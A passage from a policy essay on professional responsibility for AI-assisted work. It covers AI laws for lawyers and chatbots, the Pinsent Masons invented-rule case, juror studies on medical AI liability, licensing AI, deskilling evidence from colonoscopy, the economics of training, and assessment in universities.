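Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology has called the law largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do lawyers need an AI law* replies that those rules vary between courts and bar associations, while a statute is uniform and easier to enforce. Florida chose a narrower rule, in force since June 2026. Everyone who signs a court filing there, including people without a lawyer, vouches that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. The rule applies however the signer prepared the document, so nobody has to prove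 that AI was involved.

### The Pinsent Masons case

A London case from the same year shows how existing duties work. In March 2026 a High Court judge asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting, which produced the text of an insolvency rule that does not exist. Its answers repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, which the junior apparently never did. A senior associate and a partner approved the letter to the court without looking up the rule either.

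When the judge could not find the rule and asked where it came from, the junior used the AI again to draft an explanation. The second letter called the invented text a summary that the firm had never meant as a quotation. The senior associate approved the letter, and the partner did not see it.

In the 22 May judgment in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. Neither supervisor had known AI was involved, but both remained accountable for the junior's work. The judge considered contempt proceedings against the junior but decided they would be disproportionate. The firm agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs and reported the matter to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which can discipline all three. The judgment does not name the AI program or its developer.

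This was not a moral crumple zone, because each of the three lawyers could have prevented the first error by spending a few minutes on a free website. The judge indicated that a prompt and truthful explanation, with an apology, might have ended the matter with no action beyond payment of the clients' costs. The second letter therefore probably did the lawyers more harm than the AI's original mistake.

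Pinsent Masons already had a policy that warned that AI can invent material and required an appropriately qualified person to check AI-assisted work. The policy did little good when supervisors didn't know which work was AI-assisted. Law firms could address this by attaching a note to each draft, listing what the AI produced and which sources the author has checked.

### Making rules for many professions at once

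New Jersey's Assembly Bill A4731 would cover dozens of professions, while California's rules cover one. The state's Division of Consumer Affairs would have six months to write a model policy on generative AI, and each licensing board would then adopt it with whatever changes its profession needs. Boards would have nine months, or until their next scheduled meeting after the model policy appears.

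This would spare small boards from starting with nothing, and all professions could share rules on approving tools and reporting incidents. But a pharmacist checking a dose and an engineer approving a bridge need different checks. A commentary on Mondaq points out that the bill does not specify which experts must help write the model. The bill also sets no penalties, so two boards could punish the same conduct differently.

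The bill's definition of generative AI may also be too narrow. The version published by the New Jersey Legislature (2026) covers systems that generate unscripted output "with limited or no human oversight". If a doctor's later review counts as oversight, the policy might not apply to drafts that doctors check, which are among the most common uses. By October 2026, the bill had cleared two Assembly committees and was waiting in a third, and neither chamber had passed it.

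New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make the organisation that deploys a chatbot liable, and it does not require a professional to be involved. Jackson Lewis' *Can AI Chatbots Replace Lawyers* (2026) describes the version before the Senate in March. Under that version, a user harmed by chatbot advice that only a licensed professional may give could sue whoever owned, operated or deployed the chatbot. The user could recover actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be compulsory but would not be a defence.

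Developers who only license their technology would be exempt. A clinic that bought a chatbot would therefore have to pay and then try to recover the money under its contract. This gives clinics a reason to choose carefully, but a small clinic can't fix a fault in the model and may have little power to negotiate with its supplier.

Gonzalez (2026), the bill's sponsor, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that chatbots which claim to hold a licence should face the same standard as people who do. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts the concern about impersonation but argues that the bill reaches far beyond it and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. A cautious company might block useful answers about tenancy law or side effects,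 which would hurt people who can't afford a professional.

Dechert reports that the bill reached its third reading on the Senate floor in March 2026. It did not pass, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The bill will lapse at the end of 2026, when the two-year session ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### What jurors punish

Malpractice verdicts involving medical AI are still too rare to show a pattern, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor receives AI advice on a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. In every version, the treatment harms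 the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans and extended it to Germany. They included German doctors because German courts decide these cases without juries and rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table gives the average ratings, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

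| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, doctor follows | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, doctor overrides | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, doctor follows | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, doctor overrides | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to doctors who overrode standard advice, though among Americans the penalty for doing so shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. More surprisingly, a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose gained no clear protection. These results are evidence against legal scholars' fear that malpractice law would make doctors ignore AI whenever it departed from normal practice.

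Radiologists face a similar penalty. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants judged several cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description did not mention AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

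The same researchers then varied how the radiologist worked, in an experiment with 282 participants reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. The AI flagged the bleeding in every version. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had looked twice. Hospitals that make reviewers record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may therefore gain some legal protection, but Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh this against the extra reading time.

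These experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors would hear from experts on both sides. If the results carry over to courtrooms, an unsure doctor has a legal reason to agree with the AI. That would reduce mistaken overrides but also discourage the correct ones that human review is meant to produce. A hospital can weaken this incentive by keeping its override log and the AI's error rates ready to show a court.

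The incentive also leaves a gap in compensation. If a doctor reasonably follows wrong advice, the patient may have no claim against the doctor and must seek compensation from the hospital or the developer instead. Participants in the experiments were asked only about the doctor, so the results can't show how jurors would treat the hospital or the developer.

### Licensing the AI itself

Another approach is to treat an AI system as a practitioner. It would have to pass examinations and work under supervision before receiving a licence for a limited range of tasks, and it would lose the licence if it performed badly. In 2024 the physician David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, a former FDA official, proposed regulating clinical AI along these lines. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if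 the state authorised it and the FDA approved it.

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The supervised start and the insurance closely resemble what a licence would require, though Utah relaxed its rules for one company and did not license the software.

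Licensing is attractive because it fits cases where AI decides alone and no professional is there to answer for the decision. But *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* opposes medical licences for AI products that practise independently. It accepts that current FDA procedures are poorly suited to fast-changing software, and recommends new, voluntary routes to approval for such software instead.

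A licence also disciplines people because losing it can damage their income and reputation. Software has neither, and it has no money to compensate a patient. Some legal scholars would solve this by making AI a legal person, as the law already does with companies. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* reports that scholars are divided on the idea and argues that medical AI does not yet have that status. Licensing the company and requiring it to carry insurance would secure money for compensation without creating a new kind of legal person, and would stop the company from shifting blame onto its licensed AI.

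An examination tests only one version of a model, so the result may not hold after an update. A regulator might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a widely used system, because that would be like suspending thousands of doctors on the same day.

### Assigning responsibility for one brain scan

An institution can settle much of this in advance by dividing a decision into tasks and giving each one to whoever controls it. The table shows a proposed allocation for a hospital where AI checks brain scans for bleeding and a radiologist signs the report. Local law may assign some of the costs differently.

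| Task | Who must act | Who may override | Who pays if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the AI and test it on local scans | Hospital | Medical director, who can withdraw it | Hospital |
| Read the scan and sign the report | Radiologist | Second radiologist, if the first disagrees with the AI | Radiologist's insurer, or the hospital as employer |
| Keep the workload low enough for a proper reading | Head of department | Radiologist, who can stop taking new scans | Hospital |
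| Warn of known faults and test each update | Developer | Hospital, which can refuse the update | Developer |
| Investigate repeated careless readings | Licensing board | Court, on appeal | Nobody pays damages, but the radiologist may lose the licence |

Suppose the AI correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses the flag. If the radiologist had time to read the scan but read it carelessly, the second row applies. If the log shows that the department had sent far more scans than its own limit allowed, the hospital should pay under the third row, and the licensing board should take the workload into account. If the radiologist had learned to ignore the flags because an update had filled the list with false alarms, and the developer knew about the fault, the developer should pay most of the cost. The hospital needs to write these terms into its purchase contract, because a standard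 contract may leave it paying for the developer's mistakes.

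## Keeping experts skilled and training their successors

A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report can fairly be held responsible for it only if they could have read the scan without the software. Institutions that rely on human checking therefore have to keep their experts able to work unaided and train new ones as older ones retire. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which a beginner never develops an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it. People can also learn an AI's mistakes as if they were correct, which the article calls mis-skilling.

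### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

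Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did without it. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

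On the days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was higher than on unaided days in the same months but no better than before the doctors had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the value of AI for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If using AI had already weakened the doctors' unaided work, that would explain part of the gap. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

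The Polish study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall in the detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 examinations from before the centres introduced AI and 1,382 from after. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, although more of them were men, which would raise it. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if chance had raised those centres' rates in the first three months.

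It is also unclear how much the fall matters to patients. The doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, so they may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. Sánchez calls the result an early signal that needs testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the question with a different design (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

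| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the analysis allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall quite as large as the Polish one, but not one of about five percentage points. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Ordinary learning could also have hidden some loss of skill, since the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average.

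The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on days when they worked without AI but were still using it on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had permanently stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade when doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a clinic that plans to keep its AI, because an unexpected failure would put its doctors in the same position as those Budzyń and colleagues tested.

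A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors who already had high detection rates improved, while those with low rates stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the software, and the doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons.

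Deskilling may depend on how much of the work the machine takes over. Colonoscopy software only marks possible polyps, and the doctor still has to steer the camera and look. In a study described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, accountants who lost an automated system after more than a decade of using it had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They resemble the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but could no longer navigate without the computer.

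### Beginners who learn with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite of never-skilling. It compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed unaided after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully.

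This result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients would suggest. The study compares three endoscopists with three others, without random assignment, and endoscopists differ a great deal in skill. One unusually good doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap.

Scientific American also describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, in which researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the other group. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

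The difference may be due to the kind of AI used. An alert during a colonoscopy shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to see the polyp and decide what it is. A coding assistant can produce the finished answer, so the learner never has to work it out. People who design training should therefore ask what the trainee still does when the AI is on, which is more useful than asking whether to allow AI at all.

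### Why employers train too few people

Most professionals learn the hardest parts of their work on the job, so somebody has to employ them before they are good at it. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker explained why employers are reluctant to pay for this training. A firm has good reason to teach skills that are useful only to itself, such as knowing its filing system, but if it teaches skills that are useful anywhere, it may lose the worker to another firm. If a law firm spends $100,000 turning a graduate into a good contract lawyer, a rival that spent nothing on training can afford to offer that lawyer a higher salary.

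Professions produced experts anyway, partly because other employers can't easily tell how good a trainee has become, which makes poaching less common than the theory predicts. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) argues that the more important reason is that firms needed junior work done. Junior staff learned their profession by summarising documents, preparing routine drafts and running basic analysis, whether or not the firm cared about the profession's future.

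AI can now do many of the tasks that junior staff learn from. A firm that replaces a junior analyst with software saves a salary and also stops training an analyst, but only the saving appears in its accounts. Even if the firm keeps the junior, their training may get worse, which employment figures would not show. Someone who edits AI drafts all day can produce senior-level work without working through the problems that would have taught them to do it alone.

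### Expertise as a commons

Lovett compares a profession's experts to common land. Every firm relies on the same pool when it hires an experienced person, consults a specialist or depends on a competent regulator, and no firm can keep the others out. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, but the whole profession later has one fewer expert to draw on. A firm that keeps training people pays more than its competitors and may lose the people it trains to them.

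A profession that has stopped training looks healthy for years because its existing experts are still at work. Lovett estimates that employers paid to train the experienced people now on the job market 5 to 20 years ago. If firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the shortage of experienced people would appear between about 2030 and 2045.

Lovett argues that the shortage would matter even if AI reduced the profession's need for experts, because someone still has to check the AI, and checking depends on independent knowledge. Lovett calls this dependence the "validation tether". While anyone can notice an answer that contradicts itself or has the wrong format, only someone who could have worked out the right answer can notice a plausible one that is wrong for a particular patient or market.

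The argument is convincing for a diagnosis but weaker for work that people can check by simpler means. The lawyers at Pinsent Masons could have exposed an invented insolvency rule by looking it up, and a computer can check a formal proof. Knowledge also may not be enough. Lovett cites an experiment in which 80.7% of participants noticed errors in an AI's recommendations, yet people kept following its bad advice. Lovett thinks this was partly because participants lacked deep knowledge and partly because they treated the AI as an authority. If the second explanation is right, more training in the subject would not solve the whole problem.

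Lovett lists five factors that affect how much a profession's expertise is at risk. The risk is higher where AI can do the tasks from which beginners learn, and where the work divides easily into separate pieces. It is lower where the law requires supervised practice, where mistakes cause immediate and visible disasters, and where a strong professional association can enforce training standards. Lovett therefore considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research more vulnerable than medicine. Nursing and the building trades should be safer still, because people learn them largely through physical work that AI does not do.

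Lovett presents the depletion of a whole profession as a testable prediction and does not claim that it has happened. The economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage shared fisheries and pastures well when they set rules and monitor one another. Professional associations could set and monitor rules for training in the same way, although they are weak in some of the most exposed fields, such as software.

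### Losing the best teachers

A profession can lose expertise even if it keeps every junior post. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. Novices would pay to work for the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future earnings, and can't accept a wage below zero. They can offer only their labour, so the best experts have more applicants than places.

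Suppose a leading expert with a skill level of 100 employs ten novices. An AI system then takes over half the routine work, so the expert needs only five. The other five find jobs with a weaker expert, whose skill level is 60 and who could not afford to hire anyone before. Total output rises immediately, because AI does more of the routine work and a second expert is now producing. But the next generation has an average skill of 80 instead of 100, and it will pass that lower skill on to its own novices.

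In the model, this can slow growth so much that automation leaves people worse off over time, even though it raises output at first. The leading expert has no reason to prevent this, because novices can't pay for the places that automation removes.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If AI saves the leading expert enough supervision time to run two projects instead of one, each with five novices, all ten can stay. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of good places better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced novices go. The model assumes that novices learn only from the expert they work for. A novice who also learned from an excellent AI tutor would lose less by working for a mediocre expert.

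### Fewer jobs for people in their early twenties

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from the US payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. They adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a bad year. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations remained stable.

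An update with data to June 2026 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Since November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This measure does not adjust for events at individual firms, so we can't read the change from 16% to 19% as a trend. But the gap did widen on the new measure, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

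Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, and little from more of them leaving. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to support their own work. Both patterns are what we would expect if Lovett's argument is right.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for the level of education that occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than among ADP's customers. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it has continued to widen long after interest rates peaked. The decline among young workers is hard to see in total employment. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the same team showing that employment in the most exposed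 occupations shrank by only 0.2% across all ages in the year to April 2026, but by 3.8% among workers aged 22 to 25.

In Denmark, by contrast, generative AI had no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours during its first two years, according to a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that Lovett cites. This does not necessarily conflict with the American findings, because employers can hire fewer beginners while existing workers keep their pay and hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the adjustment in the United States came through employment rather than base pay. Denmark may also differ from the United States, or the effect may have appeared after those two years. The Danish result is a good reason not to assume that every country is losing its entry-level jobs.

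### A shortage that arrives ten years late

A hypothetical profession shows why waiting for proof is risky. It has 100,000 experts and loses 4% of them each year, so it needs 4,000 beginners a year to stay the same size. Training takes ten years. Suppose employers cut the number of beginners to 2,000 a year.

The number of experts stays the same for ten years, because the larger groups who started earlier are still qualifying. After that, 4% still leave each year, but only 2,000 people replace them. The number of experts t years later is 50,000 + 50,000 × 0.96^t, which gives about 83,000 after another ten years. It would eventually settle near 50,000.

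The table compares a profession that never reacts with one that notices the first losses and restores full entry in year 12.

| Year | Experts if entry stays halved | Experts if entry recovers in year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 96,100 | 96,100 |
| 22 | 80,600 | 80,600 |
| 30 | 72,100 | 86,000 |
| 40 | 64,700 | 90,700 |

The profession reacts when it has lost only 4% of its experts, but it loses about 15,000 more before the first new trainees qualify. It still has not fully recovered in year 40. A licensing body should therefore track the number of people starting training, because a drop in the number of experts appears a decade too late.

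Employers could reduce the fall by persuading older experts to stay. If only 3% left each year from year 10 onwards, the profession would have about 91,000 experts in year 20 instead of 83,000. The fall might do no harm if AI allowed 83,000 people to do the work of 100,000. But the example assumes that everyone who qualifies becomes an expert. If those who trained with AI learned less, the profession would lose more ability than the fall in numbers suggests.

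### Paying for practice

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now." The main proposals differ in who pays for them and how much evidence supports them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | Patients or clients lose the AI's help | Mixed results from colonoscopy |
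| Simulation | Equipment and paid time away from work | Airline pilots' practice with failures did not clearly carry over |
| Tools that ask for an attempt first | Extra minutes on each case | Better reasoning at the time, but no proof of lasting skill |
| Training levy | A charge on every employer | Economic theory |
| Required junior posts | Salaries for work that AI could do | Indirect, from professions that already require supervised practice |

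Scheduling regular unaided work may not be enough to prevent deskilling. The Polish endoscopists performed nearly half of their examinations unaided after the AI arrived, so if their skill really fell, alternating days with and without AI did not protect it. Longer breaks might work better, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss once the AI was gone. In radiology, the AI's reading can stay hidden until the doctor has saved an opinion, so the doctor gets practice and the patient still benefits from the AI.

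Simulation suits emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on real people. A hospital could rehearse a day without its AI, or a day when the AI gives wrong answers with high confidence. The exercises need to vary, since repetition may be why such practice didn't help Casner's pilots.

When an AI tool asks people to attempt a problem first, they still do the thinking that a finished answer would spare them. Lovett describes an experiment in which people judged arguments more accurately when an AI asked them questions than when it explained the answer, and a trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the workflow made them engage with the AI's reasoning. Both studies measured how people performed with the AI's help, so researchers would have to test the same people later without the AI to show that these tools protect skill.

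Unlike these remedies, a training levy would create jobs for beginners, because it would charge every employer and give the money to those that train them. It addresses Becker's problem because a firm that poaches experts would help pay for their training. In the invented profession, halving entry eventually leaves 20,000 fewer trainees, 2,000 from each of ten annual intakes. If each trainee costs an employer $30,000 a year more than they produce, replacing them would cost $600 million a year, or $6,000 for each of the 100,000 experts. The cost would rise if AI makes junior work less valuable. Employers might also claim the money for training they would have provided anyway.

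Lovett prefers subsidies and voluntary credentials to new obligations, and describes all of them as ideas to test. A licensing body that wants a firmer rule could require junior posts, or require every trainee to complete a set number of supervised cases without AI. Endoscopy already has a similar rule: trainees in the study by Orzeszko and colleagues had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. A quota of cases is probably better than a quota of posts, because an employer can fill a post with someone who learns nothing. Neither rule would solve the problem Ide describes, in which beginners have jobs but lose their places with the best experts. A levy could address that problem by paying more to the departments whose former trainees perform best.

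### Skills that can be allowed to fade

Practising without AI has drawbacks, and sometimes they outweigh the value of the skill it maintains. Suppose a regional service performs 100 colonoscopies a day on 250 days a year, and its AI breaks down on two of those days. Assume that AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, and that doctors who never practise without it see their unaided detection rate fall by six points, as in Poland.

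On the two days without AI, the doctors' lost skill would leave adenomas undiscovered in 12 patients. The service could try to prevent this with 12 unaided practice days a year, but working without AI on those days would leave adenomas undiscovered in 96 patients. If breakdowns were the only concern, the service should let the skill fade.

The answer changes if doctors with weaker skills also do worse when the AI is on, because that affects almost every patient. In this example, practice is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of more than about a third of a percentage point on the days when the AI works. The Polish doctors' rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than their earlier unaided rate. The difference may reflect such a loss, but it could also be chance. A hospital should therefore track its doctors' performance with AI over several years, as well as test them without it.

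Other skills are easier to give up. The accountants who forgot their routine tasks could probably have waited for the system to return or relearned them from a manual. A skill is worth protecting when the AI can fail without warning, the work can't wait, and relearning takes years. It is also worth protecting if it actually helps people catch the AI's mistakes. If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, it makes little sense to pay to keep all of them expert at the old task.

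Even then, a profession would need some people who can judge the AI without relying on it, if only to test new versions and investigate failures. It might need 5,000 of them instead of 100,000. That would make long training affordable, but the profession would have to choose these people early and pay them for years of practice that few employers would fund on their own.

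## Teaching and testing people whose work AI can produce

Before a profession can choose its future experts, it has to find out what each candidate can do alone. It used to rely largely on written work, because a good essay or proof took so much knowledge to produce that teachers, journals and employers treated it as evidence that its author understood the subject. AI has weakened this evidence. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, estimates that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics PhD thesis within a few weeks.

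The thesis might be correct and even important, but its readers can't tell whether the author could explain it, extend it or notice a mistake in it. The author may also have missed what people usually learn by writing one.

### What students learn when AI helps them practise

The best-known experiment on this took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned classes, nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary chatbot. The rest had a tutor version, which held the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes and gave hints instead of answers. Everyone then took a test without AI.

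KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The tutor removed most of the harm, but the improvement in practice produced no measurable extra learning. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have judged both chatbots a success. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

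GPT-4 got only about half of these problems right, so some students may have done badly because they learned wrong methods. A model from late 2026 would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That would remove one source of harm, but it would also give students less reason to check the answers they copy.

Trials published in 2025 were more encouraging. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested a GPT-4 tutor on 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Tests straight after the lessons suggested that students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in 49 minutes instead of the 60 spent in class. This tutor also had the worked solutions and took students through them one step at a time. Harvard physics students are unusually motivated, though, and a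 test on the same day doesn't measure what they remembered a month later.

In a British trial, Google's LearnLM model drafted replies to secondary school pupils who were stuck on a mathematics question, and human tutors checked every draft before sending it. The tutors made little or no change to about three-quarters of the drafts. Pupils who received the checked replies solved 66% of problems when they moved to the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils whose human tutors worked without AI. The trial had only 165 pupils, too few to establish that the AI made the difference, but there was no sign that the drafts did harm.

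In Nigeria, World Bank researchers randomly offered students six weeks of after-school English lessons with GPT-4 and a teacher to guide them. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than students who weren't offered the lessons, which is a large effect for an education programme. But the comparison group received no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional six weeks of English teaching.

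In all three trials, either the software or a teacher stopped students from simply collecting answers. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey had no such restriction, and neither did the coding assistant that left software engineers with lower quiz scores. A school that wants to use AI for practice should choose a tutor that withholds the answer, and judge the tutor by tests that students take without it.

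Teachers can also rely too heavily on AI. FutureEd describes a June 2026 draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, led by Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish experiment. It found that AI did the most harm to students whose teachers were weaker before the experiment, and that those students scored lower on standardised final exams. Sungu thinks the teachers delegated work they should have done themselves. If so, restricting AI for students while giving it freely to staff deals with only part of the problem.

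### Securing some assessments and opening the rest

In 2025 the University of Sydney began to divide its assessments into two tracks, secure and open. Staff supervise secure assessments in person and decide whether students may use AI in them. Open assessments include essays and projects that students do in their own time. Lecturers can't forbid students to use AI for these.

The second rule follows from what a university can enforce. If a lecturer bans AI from an essay that students write at home, honest students obey and lose marks to those who don't. Danny Liu, one of the system's designers, argued with Thomas Corbin and Phillip Dawson in 2025 that telling students which uses of AI are acceptable does not prevent other uses, so the university has to change the task itself.

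An institution that adopts this approach must first decide which skills its students need to have without AI. A nursing school might choose calculating a drug dose and recognising that a patient is getting worse, because a nurse may have to do either without time to consult software. It would be less likely to choose formatting a list of references. The school then tests the chosen skills under supervision, for example with a written calculation paper and an exercise in which an examiner watches the student assess an actor playing a patient. Sydney plans its secure assessments across a whole degree, so not every course needs its own exam.

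Students can use AI for the remaining work, so lecturers can make it harder. Instead of writing a care plan, nursing students could ask an AI for one, compare it with the clinical guidelines and correct it. They would practise the reviewing that many of them will do at work.

The way a university combines marks can undo the protection a secure exam provides. Suppose open tasks carry 60% of the marks in a course and the pass mark is 50%. A student whose AI earns 90% on the open tasks has 54 marks out of 100 and passes without answering any questions in the secure exam. If the open tasks carried only 40%, the same student would have 36 marks and need another 14 out of 60, less than a quarter of the exam marks. The simplest solution is to require students to pass the secure exam separately.

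Sydney's approach also has drawbacks. Long essays teach students to develop an argument over several weeks, and students may put less effort into them once they know the exam decides whether they pass. Supervised tasks are artificial, since few jobs require people to write for two hours without looking anything up. The reasoning behind the system is good, but it is too early to know whether its graduates are more capable, because students who began a three-year degree in 2025 will not finish until the end of 2027.

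### Oral exams, supervised tests and AI detectors

Universities have three main ways to check whether a student's ability matches the work. The table compares them for a course with 300 students, assuming 20 minutes for each oral exam and 15 minutes to mark each written script.

| Method | What a good result shows | Staff time | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral exam | The student can explain the work and answer questions about it | 100 hours, or 200 with two examiners | Anxious students and those less fluent in the language |
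| Supervised written test | The student can do the task alone in limited time | 75 hours of marking, plus supervision | Slow writers and some disabled students |
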